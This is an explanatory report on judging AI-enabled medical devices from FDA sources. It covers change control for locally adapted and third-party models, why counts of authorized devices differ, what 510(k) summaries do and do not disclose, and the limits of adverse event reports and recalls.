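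The FDA doesn't prohibit continuous learning. It will consider plans in which software makes the changes automatically, and it suggests that companies limit how far those changes can go. It also allows plans for local versions, adapted to one hospital or even one patient. These could fit local patients better, but two hospitals with the same product might then have different error rates, and results from one would be less useful for predicting how the product performs at the other.

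A fixed model can't adjust when scanners, patients or medical practice change, so its accuracy may decline. For most devices, it is still safer to update the model occasionally and test each update fully before release, because someone can find a bad update before it reaches patients.

### Devices built on another company's model

A device company can lock its own software, but it may not control a model it rents from another company. Suppose it sells a chatbot that advises patients on blood pressure and uses another developer's language model to write the answers. If the developer updates that model, the chatbot may start giving different advice even though the device company has changed nothing.

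In its discussion paper on generative AI, the FDA asks how device companies should detect changes to the underlying model and mentions contracts and technical controls as possible methods, according to Covington. The options for handling such changes range from internal documentation to FDA authorization before the change takes effect, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Another option is a predetermined change control plan (PCCP).

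A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) is hard to write for a device that uses a model developed by someone else. The FDA wants the plan to list specific changes, but the device company usually doesn't know what the model's developer will change next. The company could instead specify the tests that every new version must pass, but the FDA hasn't said whether that would be enough.

The best protection is a contract that lets the device company stay on one version of the model until it has tested the next. But the model's developer may eventually stop offering the old version. If it does, and the new version fails the tests, the device company has to find another model or withdraw its product.

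The FDA has also suggested that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information about their models, which device companies could then refer to in their submissions. Filing wouldn't authorize the model for any medical use, and the device company would still have to show that its product is safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). The file could help FDA reviewers understand a model whose workings the device company doesn't know. Hospitals wouldn't see the file, so they would have to ask the device company which version of the model it uses and what it tests before switching to another.

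## Reading the number of authorized devices

Companies, journalists and researchers often describe the state of medical AI by the number of devices the FDA has authorized. Most take the number from the FDA's public list, which has nearly quintupled in five years:

| Version of the list | Entries |
|---|---|
| September 2021 | 343 |
| October 2023 | 691 |
| August 2024 | 950 |
| July 2025 | 1,247 |
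| September 2026 | 1,614 |

The FDA published the September 2026 version on September 4, and its latest decision is dated June 29. The FDA's *CDRH New* (2026), a log of changes to the agency's device pages, lists no further update through September 24. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a consultancy's guide, still gave the total as 1,614 on October 15.

### How the FDA makes the list

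FDA staff compile the list themselves; companies don't apply to have a device included. According to the list's web page, staff mainly search the public summaries of the agency's decisions for AI-related terms and check how the agency has classified each device. At the time of the 950-entry version, the FDA also used material that manufacturers had published, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices*. The agency warns that the list is not comprehensive.

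This method can miss a device if its summary contains none of the terms and its device type isn't specific to AI. The list can also grow because companies describe their AI more openly, as the FDA now encourages.

The list also lags behind the agency's decisions. The FDA can't find a device this way until it has published the summary, and it then doesn't add the device until the next update. Lenz (2025) reports in *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* that the FDA didn't update the list between September 2024 and July 2025. The next version came out in early December 2025 and covered decisions only through September, according to Radiology Business' *Dozens of new AI-powered devices make FDA's list of approvals*. In 2026, the FDA updated the list in March, June and September. The FDA's 510(k) database is a better place to check on a recent product because the agency updates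 it weekly.

### Authorizations per year

Comparing two versions of the list exaggerates growth because the FDA keeps adding older devices. The October 2023 version had 691 entries, but the September 2026 version has 807 decisions from the same period, so the FDA had originally missed or not yet added at least 116. The number of entries rose by 37 percent between the October 2023 and August 2024 versions, but the number of authorizations counted by decision date rose by only 23 percent, from 807 to 996. The rest of the apparent growth came from older devices that the FDA added late.

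Counting by decision date avoids most of this problem. IntuitionLabs did so for the September 2026 version:

| Year of decision | Authorizations |
|---|---|
| 1995–2015 | 42 |
| 2016–2019 | 190 |
| 2020 | 114 |
| 2021 | 129 |
| 2022 | 162 |
| 2023 | 226 |
| 2024 | 235 |
| 2025 | 335 |
| 2026, through June 29 | 181 |

Growth has been uneven, at 4 percent in 2024 and 43 percent in 2025. The most recent figures will probably rise a little. In March 2026, the list had 331 decisions from 2025 (the number MedTech Dive gives), and by September it had four more.

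### Specialties, pathways and companies

The most detailed breakdown comes from Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*. They analyzed 1,430 authorizations through the end of 2025 and sorted them by the FDA panel responsible for each:

| Panel | All years | Share | 2020–2022 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology | 1,094 | 76.5% | 347 | 614 |
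| Cardiovascular | 136 | 9.5% | 34 | 62 |
| Neurology | 65 | 4.5% | 6 | 45 |
| Anesthesiology | 26 | 1.8% | 3 | 18 |
| Gastroenterology and urology | 24 | 1.7% | 4 | 19 |
| Others | 85 | 5.9% | 12 | 34 |

Radiology's share of authorizations fell from 85.5 percent in 2020–2022 to 77.5 percent in 2023–2025, and was 75 percent in the first half of 2026. The number of radiology authorizations rose by more than three-quarters between the first two periods, but other specialties grew faster from a small base.

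The panel doesn't always match the people who use the device. Software that flags a stroke on a CT scan is assigned to the radiology panel, but an emergency physician or neurologist may act on the alert. Most radiology entries don't necessarily detect disease, either. Lee and Youn describe 465 of the 1,094 as general software for processing or managing images. According to Carey's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*, the most common product code in the July 2025 update was for automated image processing, with 58 of the 211 new entries.

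Of the 1,430 authorizations, 1,376 (96.2 percent) were 510(k) clearances, 37 were De Novo decisions and 17 were premarket approvals. *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (Shermatov, Robin and Geuna, 2026) gives a 510(k) share of about 94 percent for an earlier version of the list with 1,247 entries. That implies roughly 75 devices took another pathway, but Lee and Youn found only 54 on the longer list. New entries can't lower the count, so the two teams must have classified some submissions differently, or one of them made a mistake. By either figure, about 19 in 20 authorizations were 510(k) clearances.

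The 1,430 authorizations belong to 576 companies, an average of 2.5 each, but a few companies have far more. IntuitionLabs counts 120 radiology authorizations for GE HealthCare, 89 for Siemens Healthineers and 50 for Philips. Lee and Youn found that start-ups hold 65 percent of all authorizations in their analysis, but their definition of a start-up includes companies founded as long ago as 2010.

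### Why published totals differ

Two papers give quite different totals for December 2025. Shermatov and colleagues counted 1,247 devices, while Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, counted 110 more. Later analyses of the list found still more decisions from that year:

| Total | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,247 | Shermatov and colleagues | The FDA list as they retrieved it in December 2025 |
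| 1,357 | Lunde | Devices through December 5, 2025, from the FDA's database and a radiology catalogue |
| 1,430 | Lee and Youn | Decisions through December 31, 2025, on the list as of March 2026 |
| 1,433 | IntuitionLabs | Decisions through December 31, 2025, on the list as of September 2026 |

The total of 1,247 matches the July 2025 version of the FDA's list, so Shermatov and colleagues probably downloaded it just before the update in early December. Lunde had a later cutoff and also used the American College of Radiology's catalogue of radiology AI. The last two totals are higher mainly because the FDA had by then added decisions from the end of the year.

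Some organizations keep their own count. The consulting firm Innolitics found 295 clearances in 2025, 40 fewer than the number of authorizations the FDA's list now shows for that year. Its *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) reports 81 authorizations for the first quarter of 2026, compared with 92 on the FDA's list.

Each of these totals may be correct, but a writer who takes last year's number from one source and this year's from another may report growth that didn't happen. A useful citation gives the version of the list and the date of its last decision, as in "1,614 authorizations through June 29, 2026, on the FDA's list of September 4".

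### What one entry represents

Each entry is one successful submission to the FDA. If a company changes a device enough to need a new 510(k), the new version gets its own entry and the old one stays. Lee and Youn kept such updates as separate records because they were studying the FDA's decisions, not the number of products.

The retinal software described earlier shows how much this matters. The report has mentioned six authorizations for devices of this type:

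| Product | Authorizations |
|---|---|
| IDx-DR, since renamed LumineticsCore | April 2018, June 2022 |
| AEYE-DS | November 2022, April 2024 |
| EyeArt | June 2023 |
| iPredict-DR | July 2026 |

These six authorizations cover four products. Someone who counted by name might find five, because IDx-DR and LumineticsCore are the same product. The September 2026 version of the list can't include iPredict-DR, because the FDA cleared it three days after the last decision in that version.

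Large companies also get successive versions of the same product cleared. Critical Care Suite 2.0, GE HealthCare's software for mobile X-ray machines, was one of 42 GE entries on an early version of the FDA's list, according to AuntMinnie's *GE Healthcare tops FDA AI device list*. In November 2026, GE announced the clearance of version 3.0, which finds feeding tubes on X-rays of adults and children, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears GE HealthCare's Critical Care Suite 3.0 Software* (2026). Once the FDA adds version 3.0 to the list, the product line will have at least two entries, though a hospital that replaces version 2.0 with it will still have one product.

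Nobody has published a count of the distinct products on the whole list, which includes new versions of devices the FDA had already cleared. Innolitics found 84 510(k) clearances in the second quarter of 2026, of which 12 were Special 510(k)s, a faster type of submission for changes to a company's own device. So at least one in seven of those clearances were for new versions, and the true share is probably higher because companies also use ordinary 510(k)s for them.

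Some products, however, contain more AI than their single entry suggests. GE's entries include whole ultrasound systems, which may contain several AI functions. Updates that a company documents internally or makes under a predetermined change control plan don't add an entry.

GE aims to have more than 200 authorizations by 2028, according to AuntMinnie's *GE HealthCare again tops FDA AI device list*. It could move toward that goal by getting new versions of its existing products cleared, so a hospital buyer can't reliably judge the range or quality of a vendor's products by its total.

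### Language models and the list

A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model that developers adapt to many tasks, and a large language model is the kind that works mainly with text. IntuitionLabs cites two reviews of the FDA list, from October 2023 and December 2024, that found no devices with language models. More recent sources disagree about whether the FDA has authorized such a device, mostly over UpDoc, the insulin software that the FDA cleared in December 2025.

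On June 25, 2026, UpDoc's maker announced FDA clearance for a product. It said that the product uses language models to talk to patients and that hospitals were starting to use it. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) connects this announcement to the December clearance, but cautions that the company could have meant a newer one that the FDA hadn't yet published. The trade publication Healthcare IT News had reported in 2024 that the company's technology used several language models, including GPT-4, which supports the connection.

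The FDA's own *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc is much less specific and never mentions AI or a language model. According to this document, patients can report their blood sugar, meals and symptoms by voice or text, and the software calculates insulin instructions from a plan set by their clinician. One component of the software is called the "UpDoc Agent". The agency classified the product as a drug-dose calculator, under a regulation originally for lung-function calculators.

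The FDA's method could miss UpDoc, because neither the wording of this summary nor the device's classification points to AI. A reader can search the list for UpDoc's submission number, K253281, but the number's absence would not show that the device has no language model.

MedTech Dive's statement that no marketed device uses generative AI in a regulated way could still be narrowly true, since a fixed calculation, not a language model, determines the insulin dose. But the conversation is part of the device the FDA cleared, and it supplies the numbers for the calculation. If a patient says "one fifteen" and the software records 150, it will apply the correct dosing rule to a blood-sugar reading the patient never gave. The evidence that the FDA has cleared a device with a language model is now fairly strong, although it comes from the company rather than the agency.

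IntuitionLabs describes a 2026 clearance for Aidoc triage software that uses a foundation model. The FDA says it will explore ways to tag devices that contain such models. Until it tags them, readers have to rely on public summaries and company announcements, and some announcements concern products that the agency hasn't authorized. In November 2026, for example, Harrison.ai announced a breakthrough designation for software that drafts radiology reports with a foundation model (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026)). This designation gives a company priority in FDA review but doesn't allow it to sell the device.

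### Does a longer list mean safer devices?

For each entry, the FDA gives the decision date, submission number, device name, company, panel and product code, with a link to the public record. The list doesn't show whether the company ever sold the device or still sells it, how many hospitals use it, or how often it makes mistakes. Software that didn't go through FDA review isn't listed.

The list can therefore grow whether devices are becoming safer or more dangerous. Suppose 2 percent of authorized devices had a serious fault in September 2021 and 1 percent did in September 2026. The average device would be safer, but the number of faulty ones would have risen from about 7 to 16. The harm to patients would also depend on which devices hospitals used and how often. To show that safety had improved, researchers would need error and injury rates for devices in use, measured the same way over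 time.

### Does it mean that review is lax?

The number of authorizations depends on how many devices companies submit and what share of them the FDA authorizes. If the FDA authorized 90 of 100 devices one year and 240 of 300 a few years later, authorizations would have nearly tripled while the success rate fell from 90 to 80 percent. The list includes only authorized devices, so readers can't tell from it whether the agency has become more or less strict.

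Other evidence on strictness is mixed. The FDA cited its holds on radiology submissions when it refused Harrison.ai's petition. Those holds show that reviewers object to some of what companies send them, but not that the agency ultimately asks for enough evidence. Critics who think it asks for too little need to examine the studies behind individual clearances and compare them with the devices' claims. They would also need the number of rejected and withdrawn applications to say whether standards had changed.

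### Does it mean that hospitals use the devices?

Shermatov and colleagues treat a device as introduced to the market once the FDA has cleared it. This is practical for a study of company performance, but clearance is weak evidence that a device is in use. UpDoc's maker announced its first hospital deployments six months after the December clearance, and other companies may never find a buyer for their devices.

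Medicare payment is one rough sign of adoption. In mid-2024, Medicare had set payment for only about 10 of the roughly 900 devices then on the list, according to a trade report quoted by IntuitionLabs. That count understates use, because hospitals can buy software without separate payment for it, and image-reconstruction software often comes with the scanner. Harrison.ai's figure of about 1 percent of diagnostic radiology tasks, which it gave in arguing for looser regulation, also suggests limited use.

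Some products are widely used. Subtle Medical, which makes image-enhancement software, says more than 1,300 scanners worldwide use its technology (Imaging Technology News, *Subtle Medical Gets FDA Clearance for CT Image Enhancement Software*, 2026). The company had 11 cleared products at the time. Its figure doesn't show how many of the scanners are in the United States, which products they run or how many patients they scan.

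To measure adoption, researchers would need to know how many hospitals have each device switched on, how many eligible patients it analyzes, and how often clinicians look at the result. A hospital considering a product can ask the vendor for these figures and for the names of hospitals that have stopped using it.

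## Reading the public summary of a device's evidence

The FDA's list shows that a device is authorized, but a buyer has to read the device's public summary to find out how the company tested it. For a 510(k), the company writes this summary, so it is partly a technical record and partly an argument for the product.

### Finding the summary

A submission number starts with K for a 510(k), DEN for a De Novo request and P for a premarket approval. Each number on the FDA's list links to the device's entry in the matching FDA database, and that entry links to a PDF of the summary. A buyer who has only a brochure can ask the vendor for the number and look it up in the database.

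Searching for a device by what it does is harder. Kavishwar and Lotter (2026) point out in *FDA AI Search* that the list doesn't let users search the text of the summaries. They retrieved a document for each of the 1,247 devices on the July 2025 list and built a website where a clinician can type a phrase such as "lung cancer CT". A language model has already extracted the main points of each summary, and the site ranks the devices by how well they match the phrase. In a test on 140 image-reading devices, a matching device came first in 83 percent of searches by disease and type of scan.

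The site is less reliable on details. A search for mammography software for GE machines returned some products that don't work with GE machines. The site is good for finding candidates, but the buyer still has to open each summary.

### What to look for

1. **Intended use.** Check the patients' ages, the type of scan or signal, and what the user is supposed to do with the result. The FDA didn't clear the device for anything else.
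2. **Predicate.** Look up the predicate's summary as well, and see whether the company compares the two devices' accuracy or only their features. If the device type began with a De Novo decision, read that summary too. ProScan's, for example, shows how many false alarms the software raised without a doctor.
3. **Test sites.** Look for how many there were, where they were, and whether any of them also supplied training data.
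4. **Number of cases.** Count the cases with and without the condition separately, because sensitivity depends only on the first group and specificity only on the second.
5. **Reference standard.** Find out who decided the right answer for each case, and whether they had better information than the software.
6. **Subgroups.** Look for separate results by age, sex, race, scanner and site, and for the number of patients in each group.
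7. **Results with intervals.** Compare the lower end of each interval with the company's goal, and check which set of cases produced the figure.
8. **Predetermined change control plan.** If there is one, the version on sale may be newer than the version the company tested.

### Three summaries

The most detailed example is a fictional summary in the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance. It describes software that screens electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, for "Disease X". The imaginary company tested the software on the records of 25,000 patients from five US health systems, and one-fifth of the patients had the disease. The reference standard was a heart ultrasound within 30 days of the recording. The software had a sensitivity of 84 percent and a positive predictive value of 55 percent, and the summary breaks these results down by race, age, recording machine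 and hospital.

It also gives the results in plain language. Among 1,000 patients like these, the software would flag 168 of the 200 who have the disease and wrongly flag 136 of the other 800.

The summary's comparison table lists a sensitivity of 87 percent for the device and 82 percent for the predicate. But the 87 percent comes from data the company used while developing the model. In the later test on 25,000 patients, the device's sensitivity was 84 percent, which is two points above the predicate's rather than five.

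It is also unclear whether the test sites include the hospitals that supplied the training data. The training data came from "Hospital A" and "Hospital B", and the five test sites are labeled A to E, but the summary states only that the training and test data were independent. Sensitivity at sites C, D and E was between 84.1 and 85.4 percent, so there is no sign that A and B inflated the overall result.

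One subgroup, Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander patients, is too small to be informative. It made up 0.3 percent of the test set, or about 75 people. If one-fifth of them had the disease, the software's sensitivity of 83.6 percent for this group would be based on about 15 patients. If the software detected 13 of those 15 cases, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from 62 to 96 percent. The sample summary has only placeholders for the subgroup intervals, but the FDA tells companies to fill them in.

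Scaida's November 2025 summary is a real example, and a fairly good one. It covers most of the checklist, including confidence intervals, but it omits the predicate's accuracy and separate results for each test site, so a reader can't repeat the check that worked for Disease X.

The summary for UpDoc, the insulin software that the FDA cleared a month later, never mentions AI. A buyer who relied on the summary wouldn't know to ask how often the model records a blood-sugar reading wrongly, or whether it does so more often for patients with certain accents.

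Some summaries give less information than they seem to. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) includes excerpts from several. One, for GE's Hepatic VCAR, lists risk analysis, design reviews, performance testing and safety testing but gives no results. Another, for a family of Siemens scanners, reports that all features met the predetermined acceptance criteria but doesn't give the criteria. Readers who find such phrases should look for the numbers elsewhere in the summary, and ask the vendor if there are none.

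### What companies report

Three research teams have reviewed hundreds of these summaries. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) covered 903 devices on the FDA's list through August 31, 2024, and recorded whether the company reported a clinical performance study for each one. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which reused the data to study recalls, defines a clinical performance study as one that evaluates safety, effectiveness and real-world performance in a clinical setting. In practice, the category included many studies of existing records.

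For 505 devices (56 percent), the company reported such a study. For 218 (24 percent), it stated that it hadn't done one, and for 180 (20 percent), the documents didn't show whether it had. Among the 505 studies, Windecker and colleagues identified 193 as retrospective, 41 as prospective without randomization and 12 as randomized. They couldn't determine the design of the other 259.

Lin and colleagues examined 691 devices that the FDA had authorized by July 27, 2023. Three of the researchers wrote a codebook, a set of rules for classifying what each summary contained, and six members of the team applied it. They found that companies often left out basic facts:

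| Information | Devices with it | Share of 691 |
|---|---|---|
| Study design | 368 | 53.3% |
| Sample size | 323 | 46.7% |
| Sensitivity | 166 | 24.0% |
| Number of test sites | 127 | 18.4% |
| Separate results for any group of patients | 60 | 8.7% |
| Possible risks to health | 42 | 6.1% |
| Demographic makeup of the patients | 31 | 4.5% |

Where companies gave a sample size, the median was 300 and the range was 5 to 374,160. Only three devices had results on patient outcomes.

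Lin and colleagues counted a device as reporting risks if its summary mentioned any possible error or harm, such as a false negative, a misread result or an electric shock. The other 94 percent of devices also have risks, since every diagnostic device can be wrong, but their makers didn't list them in the summary.

The same study found that 195 devices (28 percent) had results from a safety assessment. This category was broad, with published examples ranging from electrical safety tests to comparisons with expert-labeled brain scans. Such results were more common for De Novo devices (11 of 20) than for devices that went through a 510(k) (182 of 668), which is another reason to look up the De Novo decision behind a device type.

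Lin and colleagues found that 19 percent of summaries since 2021 gave separate results for patient groups, up from 2.5 percent of earlier ones. But the share with safety results fell from 37 to 13 percent.

Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, looked at 1,105 summaries from 2021 through 2025 for evidence on six principles of trustworthy AI from FUTURE-AI, an international guideline. They first searched for words such as "bias", "usability" and "repeatability", then judged by hand whether each passage contained real evidence. They also checked summaries with none of these words, in case a company had used different terms.

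They removed 586 summaries that had no relevant evidence and calculated their percentages from the remaining 519. Dividing by all 1,105 gives a less favorable picture:

| Principle | Example of evidence that counted | Summaries | Share of 519 | Share of 1,105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Tests with noisy or missing data | 299 | 57.6% | 27.1% |
| Universality | Tests at several institutions | 174 | 33.5% | 15.7% |
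| Usability | Tests of how clinicians use the software | 136 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| Fairness | Results for different groups of patients | 130 | 25.0% | 11.8% |
| Traceability | Records that allow an audit | 43 | 8.3% | 3.9% |
| Explainability | Highlighting the part of an image behind a result | 18 | 3.5% | 1.6% |

Salih and colleagues report that 128 of the 519 summaries, nearly a quarter, had no evidence on any principle. If the 586 they removed had none either, the share would be 714 of 1,105, or 65 percent.

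The share of included summaries with evidence on fairness rose from 13 percent in 2021 to 34 percent in 2025, while the share with evidence on usability fell from 36 to 16 percent. The share that covered at least three principles showed no clear trend.

The six principles don't matter equally to every buyer. A hospital needs some evidence that software works on different scanners and patients, but it may not need an explanation of each result. The FDA warns in its draft guidance that poorly designed explanations can significantly mislead users. The low figure for explainability is therefore less worrying than the one for universality.

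### Why the percentages differ

The three teams studied different periods, but that explains only part of the disagreement. They also divided by different totals and counted different things. Windecker and colleagues calculated many of their percentages from the 505 devices with a clinical study, while Lin and colleagues used all 691 devices. Using all devices for both makes some of the results easier to compare:

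| Information | Windecker and colleagues, share of 505 | The same, share of all 903 | Lin and colleagues, share of all 691 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 36.2% | 20.3% | 24.0% |
| Whether the study was retrospective or prospective | 48.7% | 27.2% | 44.1% |
| Information by sex | 28.7% | 16.1% | 7.1% |

The two studies nearly agree on sensitivity, which is easy to recognize in a document. They differ much more on how many devices had information about whether the company used existing data or collected new data. Lin and colleagues found this information for 305 devices, while Windecker and colleagues found it for only 246, even though their study covered 212 more devices. Both teams worked from the FDA's list, so most of the devices must be the same. Most likely, Windecker and colleagues looked for this information only in clinical studies, or Lin and colleagues were more willing to infer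 it from the text.

Lin and colleagues counted a summary as reporting information by sex only if it gave separate performance results for each sex. Windecker and colleagues seem to have used a looser rule, under which a description of the patients by sex could also count. Their sample also had more recent devices, for which companies report such results more often.

Anyone who quotes one of these figures should say what it counts and what it is a share of. Among devices with a reported clinical study, 36 percent report sensitivity. That is 20 percent of all 903 devices, so it would be wrong to write that "only 36 percent of devices report sensitivity."

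### What a missing result shows

The main objection to all three studies is that a summary contains only a small part of what the FDA sees. The FDA warns on the web page for its list that the summaries "do not include most of the information that may be submitted". A company may have tested its software on men and women separately, shown the FDA that it worked equally well for both, and left the results out of the summary. Lin et al. and Salih et al. both acknowledge this limit.

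The objection is correct, and it limits what we can conclude from some of the numbers. In the study by Windecker and colleagues, it applies to the 180 devices with unclear documents. The share of devices with a clinical study would be 76 percent if the makers of all 180 had done one, and 56 percent if none had. The evidence doesn't show where in that range the true share is. The objection doesn't apply to the 218 devices whose makers stated that they had done no clinical study. Some of those makers may have had good reason, since laboratory tests are the usual evidence for many imaging devices.

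Outsiders can rarely check what a summary leaves out. Kavishwar and Lotter found that the FDA had released the full submission, with proprietary information removed, for only about 1 percent of the devices. For the rest, a missing result could mean that the device did well on the test, that it did badly, or that nobody ran the test. A company with good results for every group has a reason to publish them, so their absence should make a buyer less confident, but only slightly, because so many companies leave such results out.

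Even if the FDA saw every result missing from the public summary and was satisfied, a hospital buying the device still lacks those results. After the FDA decides that a device may be sold across the country, a hospital has to decide whether the device will work on its own patients and machines, and for that it needs to know who was in the test.

In patients over 79, the imaginary software for Disease X had a sensitivity of 82.1 percent and a positive predictive value of 52.7 percent, both about two points below its overall results. Because the company published these figures, a hospital with many very old patients can see that the drop is small. With only the overall results, the hospital couldn't tell whether the drop was two points or 20.

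For most devices, buyers can't tell from the public summary whether the evidence fits their patients. According to Lin and colleagues, companies described the demographic makeup of the patients for only 31 of 691 devices. In 13 of those 31 studies, people from racial or ethnic minorities made up less than 20 percent of the participants. A hospital that serves mostly minority patients would have learned from those 13 summaries that the evidence came mainly from other people.

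### What the FDA requires and recommends

The rule on what a 510(k) summary must contain dates from 1992 and is older than any device on the FDA's AI list. It was last amended in 1994, according to *Content and format of a 510(k) summary* in the eCFR, the online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations. The company must identify the predicate, state the intended use, explain how the device works and compare its technology with the predicate's.

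The company has to discuss its tests only if the FDA's decision also relied on performance data, and the discussion can be brief. For clinical tests, it must describe the people tested "where applicable" and discuss the safety or effectiveness results. The rule doesn't specifically require the number of sites, results by patient group or confidence intervals. The company must also give conclusions showing that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate and performs at least as well. A sentence to that effect is therefore standard, and a buyer shouldn't treat it as additional evidence.

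The FDA asks for much more in its 2025 draft guidance. It recommends that companies include:

- a statement that the device uses AI, with an explanation of what the AI does
- the type of model and its limitations
- the size and source of the training and test data, and how the company kept them separate
- the demographic makeup of both sets of data and of the patients for whom the device is intended
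- the statistical uncertainty of the results
- any plan for updating the model

Companies may leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information. They don't have to follow the recommendations, and the guidance was still a draft in October 2026. Nearly all the summaries in the three studies date from before the guidance or from its first year, so those studies can't show whether it has improved reporting.

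A hospital can ask every vendor to fill in the draft's model card template without waiting for the final version. A vendor with a recent clearance should already have most of the information. If the vendor has no results for patients like the hospital's, the hospital will have to produce them itself before relying on the device.

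## Reading adverse event reports and recalls

A public summary describes a device as it was before the FDA's decision. Evidence about what happens afterward comes mainly from two free FDA databases. MAUDE holds reports of malfunctions, injuries and deaths, and a second database lists recalls. A hospital buyer can search both in a few minutes, but finding nothing is weak evidence that a device is safe.

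### Who has to report

Manufacturers, importers and "user facilities", such as hospitals and nursing homes, have different duties. The FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* sets them out:

| | Death | Serious injury | Malfunction | Deadline after learning of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | To the FDA | To the FDA | To the FDA, if a repeat would be likely to cause or contribute to death or serious injury | 30 calendar days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed to protect public health |
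| Importer | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the manufacturer, under the same condition | 30 calendar days |
| User facility | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the manufacturer, or to the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | No duty to report | 10 working days |

IDx designed its retinal software for primary-care offices. Doctors' offices don't count as user facilities, so an office that learns the software missed a case has no legal duty to report it. Clinicians and patients can report voluntarily.

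The FDA receives more than two million device reports a year, according to its *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*. The agency warns that these reports alone can't show how often a problem occurs or what caused it. Many events go unreported, some reports are inaccurate, and nobody knows how often people used the device without trouble. Manufacturers must report events that a device *may* have contributed to, so a report isn't an admission of fault.

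### Why wrong readings rarely become reports

Suppose Scaida, the triage software for head scans, misses a small bleed during a night shift. A radiologist who finds the bleed an hour later has little reason to check whether the software flagged it. If the radiologist misses it too and a second scan reveals it the next day, the hospital will probably attribute the error to the radiologist, who was supposed to read every scan in full.

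Even if a hospital blames the software, it doesn't have to report a malfunction. If it complains to mlHealth 360, the company has to decide whether the software malfunctioned. In the test results the company gave the FDA, the software missed 25 of 188 bleeds, so about 133 misses per 1,000 bleeds would be consistent with those results.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains that errors are even harder to identify in software that produces probabilities. If a program gives a patient an 80 percent chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the program may still be right, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If it gives the same 80 percent to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it badly overestimates the risk. Finding that error requires comparing all 100 predictions with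 the diagnoses, but the reporting system collects events one at a time. The paper adds that doctors who find a triage tool useless may ignore it, which nobody would think to report.

Failures are therefore most likely to be reported when a user can see them immediately, such as an alarm that never arrives or a glucose reading that makes no sense.

### How to search for reports and recalls

The search page of the FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* accepts a brand name, manufacturer, 510(k) number, product code, type of event or date. It covers the last ten years, according to the FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, and older reports are in downloadable files. Searching by 510(k) number alone can miss reports that a search by brand name and manufacturer would find, because each cleared version of a product has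 its own number and the field is blank in some reports.

The buyer then has to read the reports, not just count them, because one event can appear several times. The FDA's *MDR Data Files* explains that the agency creates a separate record for each party that reports an event. The agency also removes the names of the reporter and the hospital before publication, so a buyer can't call the hospital to ask what happened.

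The FDA is replacing MAUDE with the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single database for all the products it regulates. It launched AEMS in March 2026 and planned to move device reports there by the end of May. *FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS)* (Chen, 2026), a consultant's guide from June, describes the move as complete, but in late July the FDA's download page still described it as upcoming, and the MAUDE search page was still online. Until that page closes, it is safest to search both databases.

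A recall is a company's correction or removal of a device that breaks the law the FDA enforces. The company usually starts it, and the FDA then assigns one of three classes, which federal regulation 21 CFR 7.3 defines:

- Class I: there is a reasonable probability that the device will cause serious harm or death.
- Class II: the device may cause temporary or reversible harm, or there is a remote chance of serious harm.
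- Class III: the device is unlikely to cause harm.

The FDA numbers recall classes in the opposite order from device risk classes, so a class I recall is the most serious kind, even though class I devices are among the least risky.

Readers can also search the FDA's recall database by product, company or 510(k) number. Each entry gives the reason for the recall and what the company is doing about it. For software, the company often issues an update or a warning to users, so a hospital may keep using the product during the recall. A buyer should ask the vendor whether the version on offer includes the correction.

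### What MAUDE contains about AI-enabled devices

Babic and colleagues examined 943 adverse event reports from 2010 through 2023 on AI-enabled devices cleared through the 510(k) pathway. Of these, 857 (91 percent) were reports of malfunctions, 84 of injuries and 2 of deaths.

Two products accounted for 594 of the reports, or 63 percent. A bioMérieux laboratory system that identifies microbes had 319, mostly of misidentified organisms. DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor had 275, mainly about wrong readings. Both give results that a user can check against another test. The main product code for radiology triage software, QAS, had two reports.

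These numbers don't show that the microbe system is dangerous or that triage software is safe. Babic and colleagues point out that a company may have many reports because it is unusually careful about filing them. Some of DarioHealth's reports describe user errors, such as an expired cartridge of test strips. A platform for monitoring patients remotely had only two reports, but both said it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

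The event types can also mislead. Both deaths involved users of the DarioHealth monitor, and both reports indicated that the device wasn't the cause. In another case, HeartFlow, which analyzes heart scans, gave a false negative for a patient who later developed serious chest pain and needed an urgent procedure. The company traced the error to an analyst rather than the software. Babic and colleagues consider "injury" the wrong label, but the company was right to report the event because the reporting rules cover user error as well as faulty devices. However, the event doesn't belong in a count of injuries caused by AI.

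Many reports lack basic facts. Among reports on AI-enabled devices, 73 percent didn't include whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43 percent for devices in general. The date of the event was missing from 32 percent, compared with 22 percent. Some of these gaps exist because the FDA leaves many fields out of the public files for voluntary reports.

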